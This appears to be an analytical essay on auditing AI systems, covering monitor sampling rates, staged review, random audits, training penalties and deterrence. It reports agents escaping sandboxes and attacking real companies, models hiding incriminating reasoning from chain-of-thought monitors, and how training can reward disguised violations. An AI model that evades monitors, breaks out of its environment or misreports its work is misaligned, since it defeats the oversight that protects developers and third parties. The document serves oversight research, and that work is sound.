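According to ai.rud.is, a monitor that reads both prompts and outputs covers roughly half of all text from agent software. This share is higher than the 25 percent rate, probably because an agent's earlier steps reappear in the prompts of its later ones. If a passage appears in three calls and the monitor has a 25 percent chance of reading each call, it has a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.75³) of reading the passage at least once.

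Sampling is much more likely to catch long violations than short ones. A monitor that samples a quarter of all calls has a 94 percent chance of reading at least one step of a ten-call violation, but only a 25 percent chance of reading a single-call violation.

Reading it is only the start. Let s be the share of calls that the monitor samples, m the chance that it flags a violation it reads, f the chance that the second stage passes the case on, and d the chance that the human reviewer recognises it. A single-call violation then comes to light with probability

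s × m × f × d.

Suppose s is 25 percent, m is 80 percent, and f and d are both 90 percent. (Only the figure for s comes from Anthropic.) The product is about 16 percent. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 18 percent, while doubling the sampling rate would raise it to 32 percent. The share that a machine reads is the smallest factor here, so it has the most room to grow, and increasing it costs far less than increasing human attention.

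### Why there is a second stage

When violations are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a week's sample contains a million runs, 10 of which include a violation. The first monitor flags 8 of those 10, along with 1 percent of the runs without violations, or about 10,000. Reviewers who picked 50 flagged runs at random each week would find an average of 0.04 violations a week, or about one every six months.

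A second model can then reread these runs. If it keeps 90 percent of the violations and only 42 of the honest runs, the reviewers get about 49 cases, of which about 7 are real violations. The share of reviewed cases that are violations rises from less than 0.1 percent to about 15 percent, with the same amount of reading.

This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the same honest runs confuse both models, the second can't shrink the pile that far without throwing out most of the violations too. (A system that can influence one score may also be able to influence the other, which a later section takes up.)

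It also matters whether 50 cases a week is a quota or just the number that usually pass the filter. A quota raises the threshold for review when traffic increases, so a case that a person would have read in a quiet week might go unread in a busy one. If the threshold is fixed instead, the same case is always read, but review takes more hours as traffic grows.

The August rates are already somewhat out of date. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. If the number of human reviews stays at 50, each such extension reduces the share of monitored activity that people review.

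The same post describes a classifier that watches test environments in real time. When a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The rule is purely signal-contingent, since a person reviews a task only when the classifier flags it. Because the classifier blocks the action before the review, a slow reviewer does less damage than in offline monitoring, but a false alarm now stops a task from finishing as well as wasting the reviewer's time.

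### Checking old conversations

Anthropic has also used staged review on records it already had. About 50,000 contractors talked to its models and rated the answers between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic learned that its usual biological-weapons filters had not been running on these conversations, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written.

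The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 110,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

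Reviewers therefore read all the flagged conversations that had no obvious explanation. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, the audit rate for those was 8 percent. A lower rate makes sense there because red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so a flag is weak evidence of misuse. But a rate of zero would have made red-teaming the safest place for real misuse, which the equalising rule is meant to prevent.

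The 30 clean transcripts make widespread misuse among the red-teamers unlikely, but the rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. For the 62, the only uncertainty is whether the readers judged each one correctly.

A developer can do a review like this only if it has kept the records. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, mainly because harmful projects can consist of requests that each look innocent. A reviewer who sees one request at a time may approve them all. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as a single report before it can decide which reports to audit. Treating several requests as one report requires keeping them, so customers who wanted nothing retained lose some privacy.

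### Searching 481 million transcripts

The second case, which was much larger, appears in Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that this search had left out, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training.

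The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The sweep found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done the second stage, because reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

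The first stage differs from an ordinary suspicion score because a web address is not suspicious in itself. But a transcript without any trace of the internet can hardly contain an attack over the internet, so discarding it loses little. Similarly, the agency described by Estornell and colleagues skips applicants who had nothing to gain by lying. Because the search looks only for attacks over the internet, it reveals little about violations that need no internet connection.

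Finding the four known incidents again was a useful test of the search on real cases, but four cases are too few to show much. A search that finds only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a search that finds one is more likely to find the others.

A developer can run a stronger test by planting violations. If a monitor catches all 59 of 59 planted violations, its true catch rate is unlikely to be below 95 percent, because a monitor with exactly that rate would catch all 59 only about 5 percent of the time. The result applies to real violations only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

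### What a clean random sample can show

To find kinds of violation that nobody thought of, reviewers have to read outputs that the monitor did not flag, because neither planted nor flagged cases can reveal such violations. Reading unflagged outputs also solves the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, the monitor flags 100 of them, and the staff have time for 200 reviews. They read all 100 flagged outputs and a random 100 of the other 9,900. This is a mixed rule, with an audit rate of 100 percent for flagged outputs and about 1 percent for the rest.

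Say they find no violations at all. For the flagged outputs, that settles the matter if the reviewers made no mistakes. For the others, let v be the share that contain a violation. The chance of drawing 100 clean outputs is about

(1 − v)¹⁰⁰.

This falls to 5 percent when v is about 3 percent. A clean sample of 100 is therefore still compatible with nearly 300 violations among the outputs that nobody read. (A handy approximation is that n clean reviews rule out rates above 3/n at this level of confidence.)

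| Random reviews, all clean | Highest plausible share of violations | Highest plausible number among 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 570 |
| 100 | 2.9% | about 290 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 96 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 28 |
| 3,000 | 0.08% | about 8 |

The figures are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero, but they restrict what a developer can claim. If the 100 flagged outputs had included 20 violations and the random sample none, the data would fit a monitor that caught nearly every violation, but also one that caught 20 out of 310, or 6 percent.

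The limits assume that reviewers recognise every violation. If they notice only half of them, 100 reviews provide about as much evidence as 50 perfect ones, and the limit rises to nearly 6 percent.

If the random sample turns up one violation, the best estimate is that there are 99 among the unflagged outputs, with a plausible range from 3 to about 540. That range is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless. The review that found the violation is still probably the most valuable of the 200, because it proves that the monitor has a blind spot and gives the staff an example to study.

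Shifting more reviews from flagged to random outputs doesn't help much. With 50 flagged and 150 random reviews, the upper limit on unflagged violations falls from about 290 to about 195, but half of the outputs most likely to contain a violation go unread. A developer can do better by pooling random samples across weeks. If conditions stay the same, ten weeks of 100 random reviews each give the same precision as 1,000 reviews at once. But each new model or change of use weakens the case for pooling, and models now change every few months.

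Planted violations give a tighter limit on the total number of violations, provided they resemble real ones. If tests with planted violations show that a monitor catches at least 80 percent of violations, and reviewers confirm 12 among the outputs it flagged, the total should be around 15 or fewer. The random sample is much less precise, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what a violation looks like. Because the two methods have such different weaknesses, a small audit budget should probably cover both.

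### How many audits does a rare failure need?

Random audits work well when a failure is common. One such failure may be approving AI-written work without understanding it. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. In a *comprehension audit*, auditors would pick approvals at random and ask the approver to explain what the work does and why it is safe.

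If a quarter of the approvers can't, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. With 17 audits this passes 99 percent. The same calculation for rarer failures gives much larger numbers:

| Share of cases with the failure | Audits for a 99% chance of finding one | Time at 50 audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | under 1 week |
| 5% | 90 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 459 | 9 weeks |
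| 0.1% | 4,603 | 1 year and 9 months |
| 0.025% | about 18,400 | 7 years |

The last row uses a real rate. Anthropic used automated scans to find that in about 0.025 percent of one model's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. A human reviewer drawing episodes at random would have needed to read 4,000 on average to find one such episode.

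The behaviour was concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface. A reviewer who knew that could have found examples much faster. If the subset made up 1 percent of all episodes and contained every case, 2.5 percent of its episodes would show the behaviour, and about 180 random audits within it would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Once someone has chosen a suitable class of episodes, uniform sampling within it can find failures that uniform sampling of all episodes is likely to miss.

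Finding at least one failure is also much easier than showing that there are few. Seventeen comprehension audits without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 16 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a violation occurs less than once in a million outputs, reviewers would need to read about 3 million at random and find no violations. At 50 a week, that would take more than a thousand years. Claims about very rare violations therefore need evidence other than random human review.

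### Long documents

Models also produce long reports, and auditing one can take up all the review time budgeted for a week. The reviewer then has to choose which of its claims to check. Suppose a report makes 400 claims and she has time to check 40. If 20 are false and she picks at random, she has an almost 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, her chance of catching it is 10 percent, and the report's conclusion may depend on that claim.

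She can improve on this by working backwards from the conclusion. If it depends on 12 of the claims, she checks all 12 and uses the other 28 checks on a random sample of the remaining 388. The first part is report-contingent, since she chooses those claims based on the report's argument. She uses the random sample to estimate how careful the writer was in general. She can then vouch for the claims the conclusion depends on, but not for the whole document.

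To find what a document leaves out, a reviewer needs access to the underlying records. Anthropic tried this with its August report. According to The Next Web, it gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude called the section it examined largely faithful, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the company had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

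The model's review included a note that the reviewer was a Claude model and the assessment was of Claude models. A person with no stake in the result could check the model's objections fairly quickly, because each one was about something specific. Its approval of the rest is harder to verify, for the same reason that it is harder to verify outputs a monitor didn't flag.

### Quick reviews and thorough ones

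Reviewing fifty cases a week leaves little time for each. A full investigation can take much longer, as the four cybersecurity incidents show. They involved seven runs, each with the model actively working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. On 30 July, after a preliminary analysis, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers later reran the models from various points with altered evidence, questioned them, and examined their internal activity. Anthropic then withdrew its earlier explanation as too strong and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward continuing.

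The first reading had caught the violations but got their cause wrong. This is a version of Rablen's choice between many quick audits and a few thorough ones. Developers can again ease the tradeoff by working in stages, using quick reviews to choose which cases to review thoroughly. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth but gave the fourth only a preliminary review, because it had surfaced later and involved an early version of an older model. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to investigate all four. Its agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's selection of transcripts.

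### When the flags outrun the reviewers

Anthropic also reviews its models' training environments, which are automatically scored tasks. A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating thousands of times, so auditing it once may do as much good as auditing thousands of outputs. An automated review covered every environment, and a person had to decide each flagged case, which makes this another signal-contingent rule.

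Anthropic says that by spring 2026, teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. If 60 flagged cases arrive each week and the reviewers can decide 50, the backlog passes 500 within a year, however well the monitor ranks them. The reviewers can then raise the threshold for review, work faster or ask for fewer new cases. Working faster can lead to mistakes that go unnoticed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. Rechecking a random sample of dismissed flags would measure how often this happens. If one dismissal in ten is wrong, 44 rechecks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one example.

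In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month to limit new cases. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and allowed each of those back only after a fix.

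## Can an AI system be deterred, or only caught?

A taxpayer who gets caught pays a fine. An AI system has no income or savings, so its developer needs another penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests lowering the system's reward during training, taking away some of its tools or memory, or cutting it off from other agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds banning it from certain activities, confiscating any assets it holds, modifying it and destroying it.

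These measures could change an AI system's conduct in three ways. Penalties in training can make violations rarer in the finished system. A system that reasons about consequences might avoid violations because it expects an audit, as a taxpayer does. And after an audit finds a violation, the developer can restrict, retrain or withdraw the system, which works even if the system never anticipates this.

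### Penalties in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output earns a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more frequent. Suppose an honest output earns 0, a violation that nobody notices earns g, and a violation that a reviewer finds costs F. If reviewers check a share p of the outputs and never miss a violation, a violation earns

(1 − p)g − pF

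on average. Training discourages violations only if this is negative, which requires

p > g/(g + F).

This is the tax threshold again, but it no longer depends on anyone looking ahead. The model doesn't have to know that reviewers exist.

With g = 1 and F = 4, the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose the model commits 100 violations during training and reviewers check 5 percent of them. The 95 they miss add 1 each and the 5 they find subtract 4 each, for a total of +75. Training therefore makes violations more common, even though reviewers penalised every one they saw. At a review rate of 30 percent, the total is −50 and violations become rarer.

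Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two cases. Even if the monitors had missed nothing in those samples and every finding had led to a penalty, F would have had to be more than four times g for deterrence.

Unlike a legislature, a developer can set F as high as it likes. With F above 19, a 5 percent review rate is enough to make the average reward for a violation negative. But if a model tries a particular violation only ten times in training, there is a 60 percent chance that none of those attempts is reviewed, and training will then only have rewarded the violation. Becker's enormous, rarely imposed fine works on people because they can fear it without having paid it, whereas a penalty in training has no effect until the model incurs it.

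### When reviewers misjudge what they see

Reviewers also have to recognise a violation when they read one. Let d be the share of reviewed violations that they recognise, and e the share of reviewed honest outputs that they wrongly penalise. The condition becomes

p > g/(d(g + F) − eF).

| Violations recognised (d) | Honest outputs penalised (e) | Review rate needed, F = 4 | Review rate needed, F = 19 |
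|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | impossible | impossible |

A higher penalty can make up for missed violations, but it can't help if reviewers penalise honest work as often as violations, because training then discourages both equally.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives an example where recognition is hard. An agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and can make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check. Either step may hide a real problem with the physics, but a reviewer who checks only that the run finished would reward it.

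Recognition may also be getting worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code volume had risen while review comments per line had fallen. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new library became worse at reading and debugging code.

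Mistakes in the training software can also undo a penalty. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a weighting bug at Anthropic trained an early version of a model on misbehaviour that it should have reported, and the team restarted training. Even a penalty that works as intended can teach a model to make its violations look innocent, a problem covered in the next section.

### Does the prospect of an audit change anything?

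After training, a model stays the same until the developer changes it. Until that change, audits of the model's work can affect its behavior only if it predicts them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that capable agents will respond to sanctions. An agent already changes its plan when a tool is slow or a route is blocked, and it would take a sanction into account in the same way. On this view, an agent can be deterred as long as it has a goal and knows that a violation would set that goal back, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't respect the law.

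A sanction deters only if it affects whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will even confess to Betty's offences, and only punishing both will work. Similarly, shutting down one copy of an AI system does little to set back its goal if thousands of other copies are still pursuing it, so F is close to zero even if the shutdown looks drastic.

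Arbel and colleagues propose to solve this with companies run by AI systems and owned by people. Such a company would own the computing power its systems need, so it would have something to lose if a court ordered it to pay damages.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) extends the argument to a system that needs zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. The system can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys if it expects a sanction that would make stealing worse for it. But people will impose the sanction only if they lose less from doing so than from the theft. If they would lose 8 by shutting the system down and 5 from each theft, they will let each theft pass, and the system can predict this.

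DeBardeleben argues that "deterrence" is the wrong word for any of this. A human operator knows he may lose his job over a bad decision, and that affects what he decides. Most deployed AI systems have no lasting interests of their own, so retraining one after an incident is an engineering repair. Being able to predict a consequence doesn't give a system a stake in it. DeBardeleben expects that building in such a stake could also backfire, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

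Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the 2026 incidents that matches classical deterrence. The consequences fell on the developers, their partners and the victims, not on the systems. But the incidents are limited evidence that AI systems can't be deterred, because they exclude any violation that the prospect of an audit prevented.

An experiment can avoid that problem. In Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, one copy of GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another decided whether to approve them, with an audit 30 percent of the time. The trader gained from an approval and paid a penalty if an audit exposed a breach of the rules. If false and honest reports take equal effort to write, the usual threshold gives the detection rate needed in each version:

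| Version | Gain | Penalty | Detection rate needed | Audit failure rate | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

Since detection could not exceed 30 percent, misreporting should have been profitable in the first two versions and could have become unprofitable only in the third. The trader's behavior barely changed. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits for the low number of bad approvals, but in their baseline tests, fewer than 1 percent of approved trades broke the limits even without audits. The model probably followed the rules mostly for other reasons, as do many taxpayers who pay even though evasion would be profitable. The study assumed that audits always reveal the truth, and it tested only one older model, so newer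 systems may respond more.

Some systems respond to being watched, or to what they are told about the rules. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Claude Mythos 5 was more candid when told nobody was observing it, which suggests observation can change what a system reveals without making it behave better. They also report that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when it had cues that its target was off limits. Those cues concerned what the model was allowed to do, so the result doesn't show that it feared a penalty.

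A better test would announce different audit rates to the same system and check whether violations fall as the rate passes the threshold. Until someone finds such an effect, a developer has little reason to rely on the threat of an audit to prevent violations in outputs that nobody reads.

### One finding for every copy

Detection can do more against AI violations than it does against tax evasion. Catching one tax evader reveals little about the next taxpayer, but copies of an AI system share the same weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. If one copy breaks a rule in some situation, the others are likely to break it in similar ones. The developer can correct all the copies at once by retraining the model or removing a permission.

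Repeated violations are also easier to find. If reviewers check a random 5 percent of outputs and recognise any violation they see, the chance that they find at least one of n separate violations is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Violations | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

On average, the first violation reviewers catch is the 20th. If a faulty model would otherwise commit 1,000 violations, a developer who fixes the fault at that point prevents about 980 of them without deterring anyone. By contrast, a tax authority that catches one of 1,000 evaders still has 999 to find.

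The developer has to review flagged cases quickly, though. If the copies commit 20 violations a day and a flagged case waits a week, another 140 occur in the meantime.

An AI system that ignores the prospect of an audit is like group A in the earlier two-group example, except that catching one member can stop the whole group. This strengthens the case for putting reviews where they are most likely to find something.

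When AI systems share weights, reviewers may also miss the same violation in every copy. Suppose reviewers recognise only half of all violations. If they miss individual cases at random, their chance of finding at least one of 20 is still 40 percent, and it rises to 92 percent for 100. But if they cannot recognise half of all kinds of violation, their chance of catching a repeated violation cannot exceed 50 percent, however often it is repeated.

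Copies of a model may also behave differently in different situations. Anthropic's February Risk Report distinguishes models that persistently pursue dangerous goals from models that do so only occasionally, in some situations. A finding in one setting may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves in another, and a fix may not work there.

Under the uniform rule, a single grave violation has only a 5 percent chance of review. If the harm is irreversible, a later audit can only prevent a repetition. DeBardeleben concludes that control should depend on how much a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. If 50 of 1,000 actions could do irreversible damage and the staff have time for 50 reviews, they can review all 50 before they take effect. The other 950 would then have no human review, so this makes sense only if the system can't disguise a dangerous action as a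 routine one.

### Will the developer act on what it finds?

A tax authority that cannot commit to audits in advance is tempted to skip them. An AI developer may carry out its audits but then be tempted to ignore the results, because a pause is expensive and rivals keep working.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Warning signs had appeared in late May, but according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI did not escalate them and resumed its evaluations after a partial fix.

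After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and they succeeded by exploiting weaknesses the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

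The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

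OpenAI also withheld a finished model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

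Of these decisions, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a developer will act on what it finds, because the company gave up a product over the model's conduct. Both training pauses followed containment failures, and the first came only after the attack had damaged another company.

A company that promises to act on a finding may also fail to do so. OpenAI says it will respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which responses are appropriate, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

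In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a firmer promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But the same audit finding can now lead to a pause one month and not the next, depending on what a rival has released.

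In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic justifies continued development by weighing the risks against the benefits. It judges the risks low and says that staying in business puts it in a position to do beneficial things. The company still stops particular work, as in April, when it froze changes to its training environments.

A cost-benefit test gives the wrong answer if the developer counts only its own costs. Suppose a finding implies a 10 percent chance of an incident that would cost the developer 300 and everyone else 700, while a pause would cost the developer 50. The developer's own expected loss is 30, which is less than the cost of pausing, so it carries on, although the total expected loss is 100. If it were liable for all the damage, it would pause. Liability can therefore deter a company in the ordinary economic sense, whether or not its models can be deterred.

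Another solution is to set the response before anyone knows what the audits will find. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI now requires its incident responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. Bodkin and colleagues propose a broader rule for comprehension audits. If the people responsible for a piece of research can't explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, work on it would stop, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

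Such a rule is only a proposal, and a company that adopted it could later repeal it. But it would put pressure on people who can anticipate an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's advice more carefully. An engineer who may have to explain a model's code next week has a reason to read it before approving it.

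## What changes when an AI system can affect its monitor's score?

In the running example, the auditor read the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 outputs and found 12 of the 20 violations, because violations tended to score higher than honest work. An AI system can weaken this tendency without planning to. If training rewards violations that the monitor misses, those violations become more common, and the score becomes less useful for finding violations.

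The shaping-cost model still applies, with a broader idea of cost. A fraudulent claimant pays for a forged receipt. An AI system may have to take extra steps or do its task less well to avoid a flag, so a disguised violation earns less than an open one. Call the difference c, and let g = 1 and F = 4 as before. Under the equalising rule, the auditor makes every violation unprofitable by checking 20 percent of flagged outputs and a share (1 − c)/5 of unflagged ones. With 50 flagged outputs and 950 unflagged ones, that takes the following audits:

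| Cost of escaping a flag | Audit rate for unflagged outputs | Audits of flagged outputs | Audits of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 10 | 19 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 10 | 0 |

A developer with only 50 audits can reach full deterrence if c is about 0.8 or higher.

The table assumes that audits deter violations, either through penalties in training or because the system expects consequences. If audits find violations but don't deter them, how hard it is for the system to change its score still matters, because it affects how many violations are flagged.

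### When escaping a flag is expensive

An AI system tends to have a hard time affecting its monitor's score when the monitor relies on facts the system can't easily change and the monitor's verdicts aren't used in training. For example, network equipment outside the system's control can record an internet connection. When an OpenAI research model gained internet access in September, the company's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

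OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew how the July attack had gone when it ran the replay.

A record of an agent's actions is useful only if the agent can't edit it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives guidelines for the safety evidence a developer should have before it continues a major reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is to keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts that allow each record to be written only once.

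Using several monitors can make it even harder for a system to disguise its behavior. Business Today describes a first layer of probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and then agents that investigate the full transcript. If any of these can raise the alarm, the system has to fool all of them, which is at least as hard as fooling the one that is hardest to fool.

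Under these conditions, a developer can spend nearly all its audits on flagged outputs and review a few of the others at random to check that the conditions still hold.

### How training makes it cheaper

Suppose a developer penalises every output that the monitor flags. An open violation is flagged 60 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, and training makes open violations rarer. A disguised violation is flagged only 10 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the system ever produces one, training makes disguised violations more common. Flags become rarer either way, so someone who looked only at the monitor's results might think the system was improving.

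Random human reviews can reverse this incentive. If reviewers check a share p of the unflagged outputs and penalise the violations they find, a disguised violation earns 0.5 − 4.5p, which is negative once p exceeds about 11 percent. (This leaves out false alarms and assumes that reviewers recognise the disguised violation.)

Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward may not be enough. A grader that penalises the same visible signs has much the same effect as including them. So does training ten versions of a system and keeping the one with the fewest flags. If each version commits 20 violations, but nine trigger 12 flags each and the tenth triggers one, the developer will keep the tenth. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving one monitor only for checking, much as researchers keep test data out of training.

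Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If graders reward reasoning that looks well behaved, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still misbehave. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, graders have accidentally had access to the reasoning in some training runs.

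In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied a related problem with human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's work and training pushes the ratings up. When raters see only part of what the system did, which is called *partial observability*, training rewards what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the system learns to make its work look better than it is, to sacrifice real quality to make a good impression, or both.

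Suppose careful work is worth 8 but its final result looks like a 6, while sloppy work is worth 3 but its final result looks like a 9. If raters see only final results, training will favour the sloppy work. If raters inspect the full record in a share p of cases, careful work scores 6 + 2p on average and sloppy work scores 9 − 6p. Careful work scores higher once p exceeds 37.5 percent.

Lang and colleagues also found that a developer who knows exactly what raters can't see can sometimes work out the true ratings from their feedback, but that in other realistic cases the feedback isn't enough.

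Graders who see an AI system's chain of thought may teach the system to disguise its reasoning, but hiding it from them makes them easier to mislead about what the system did. A reasonable compromise is to give graders full records of the system's actions and show the reasoning only to monitors whose verdicts never affect the reward.

### What OpenAI has measured

In March 2026, the reasoning of OpenAI's models seemed hard to disguise. The company had begun to test how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to, for example by avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In an accompanying study of more than 13 models, most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, although the same models controlled their final answers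 38 to 69 percent of the time.

By September this had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra, says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to. The news site Forkast gives the rate of control as 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. These figures may not be comparable with those from March, because control depends on the length of the reasoning.

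OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This figure alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor caught a smaller share of its violations. Suppose Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 80. If the monitor caught 40 of Astra's, Astra could have committed 50 violations with 80 percent caught, or 100 with only 40 percent caught. The unflagged tasks would contain 10 violations in the first case and 60 in the second, and someone would have to read a few thousand of those tasks, chosen at random, to tell which case was true.

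Most of the fall in flags probably reflects a real improvement. Astra also did better in separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authority, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it was asked to evade monitoring. But a fall in flags doesn't prove that a model is safer if the model has also become harder to monitor.

The cost of a disguise, c, may also depend on the violation. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and says the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. If c is 0.2 for simple violations and 0.9 for complicated ones, the audit rates for unflagged outputs should be 16 and 2 percent, respectively. Random reviews would then do the most good on tasks where one short, simple action can cause serious harm.

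### When the system knows it is being watched

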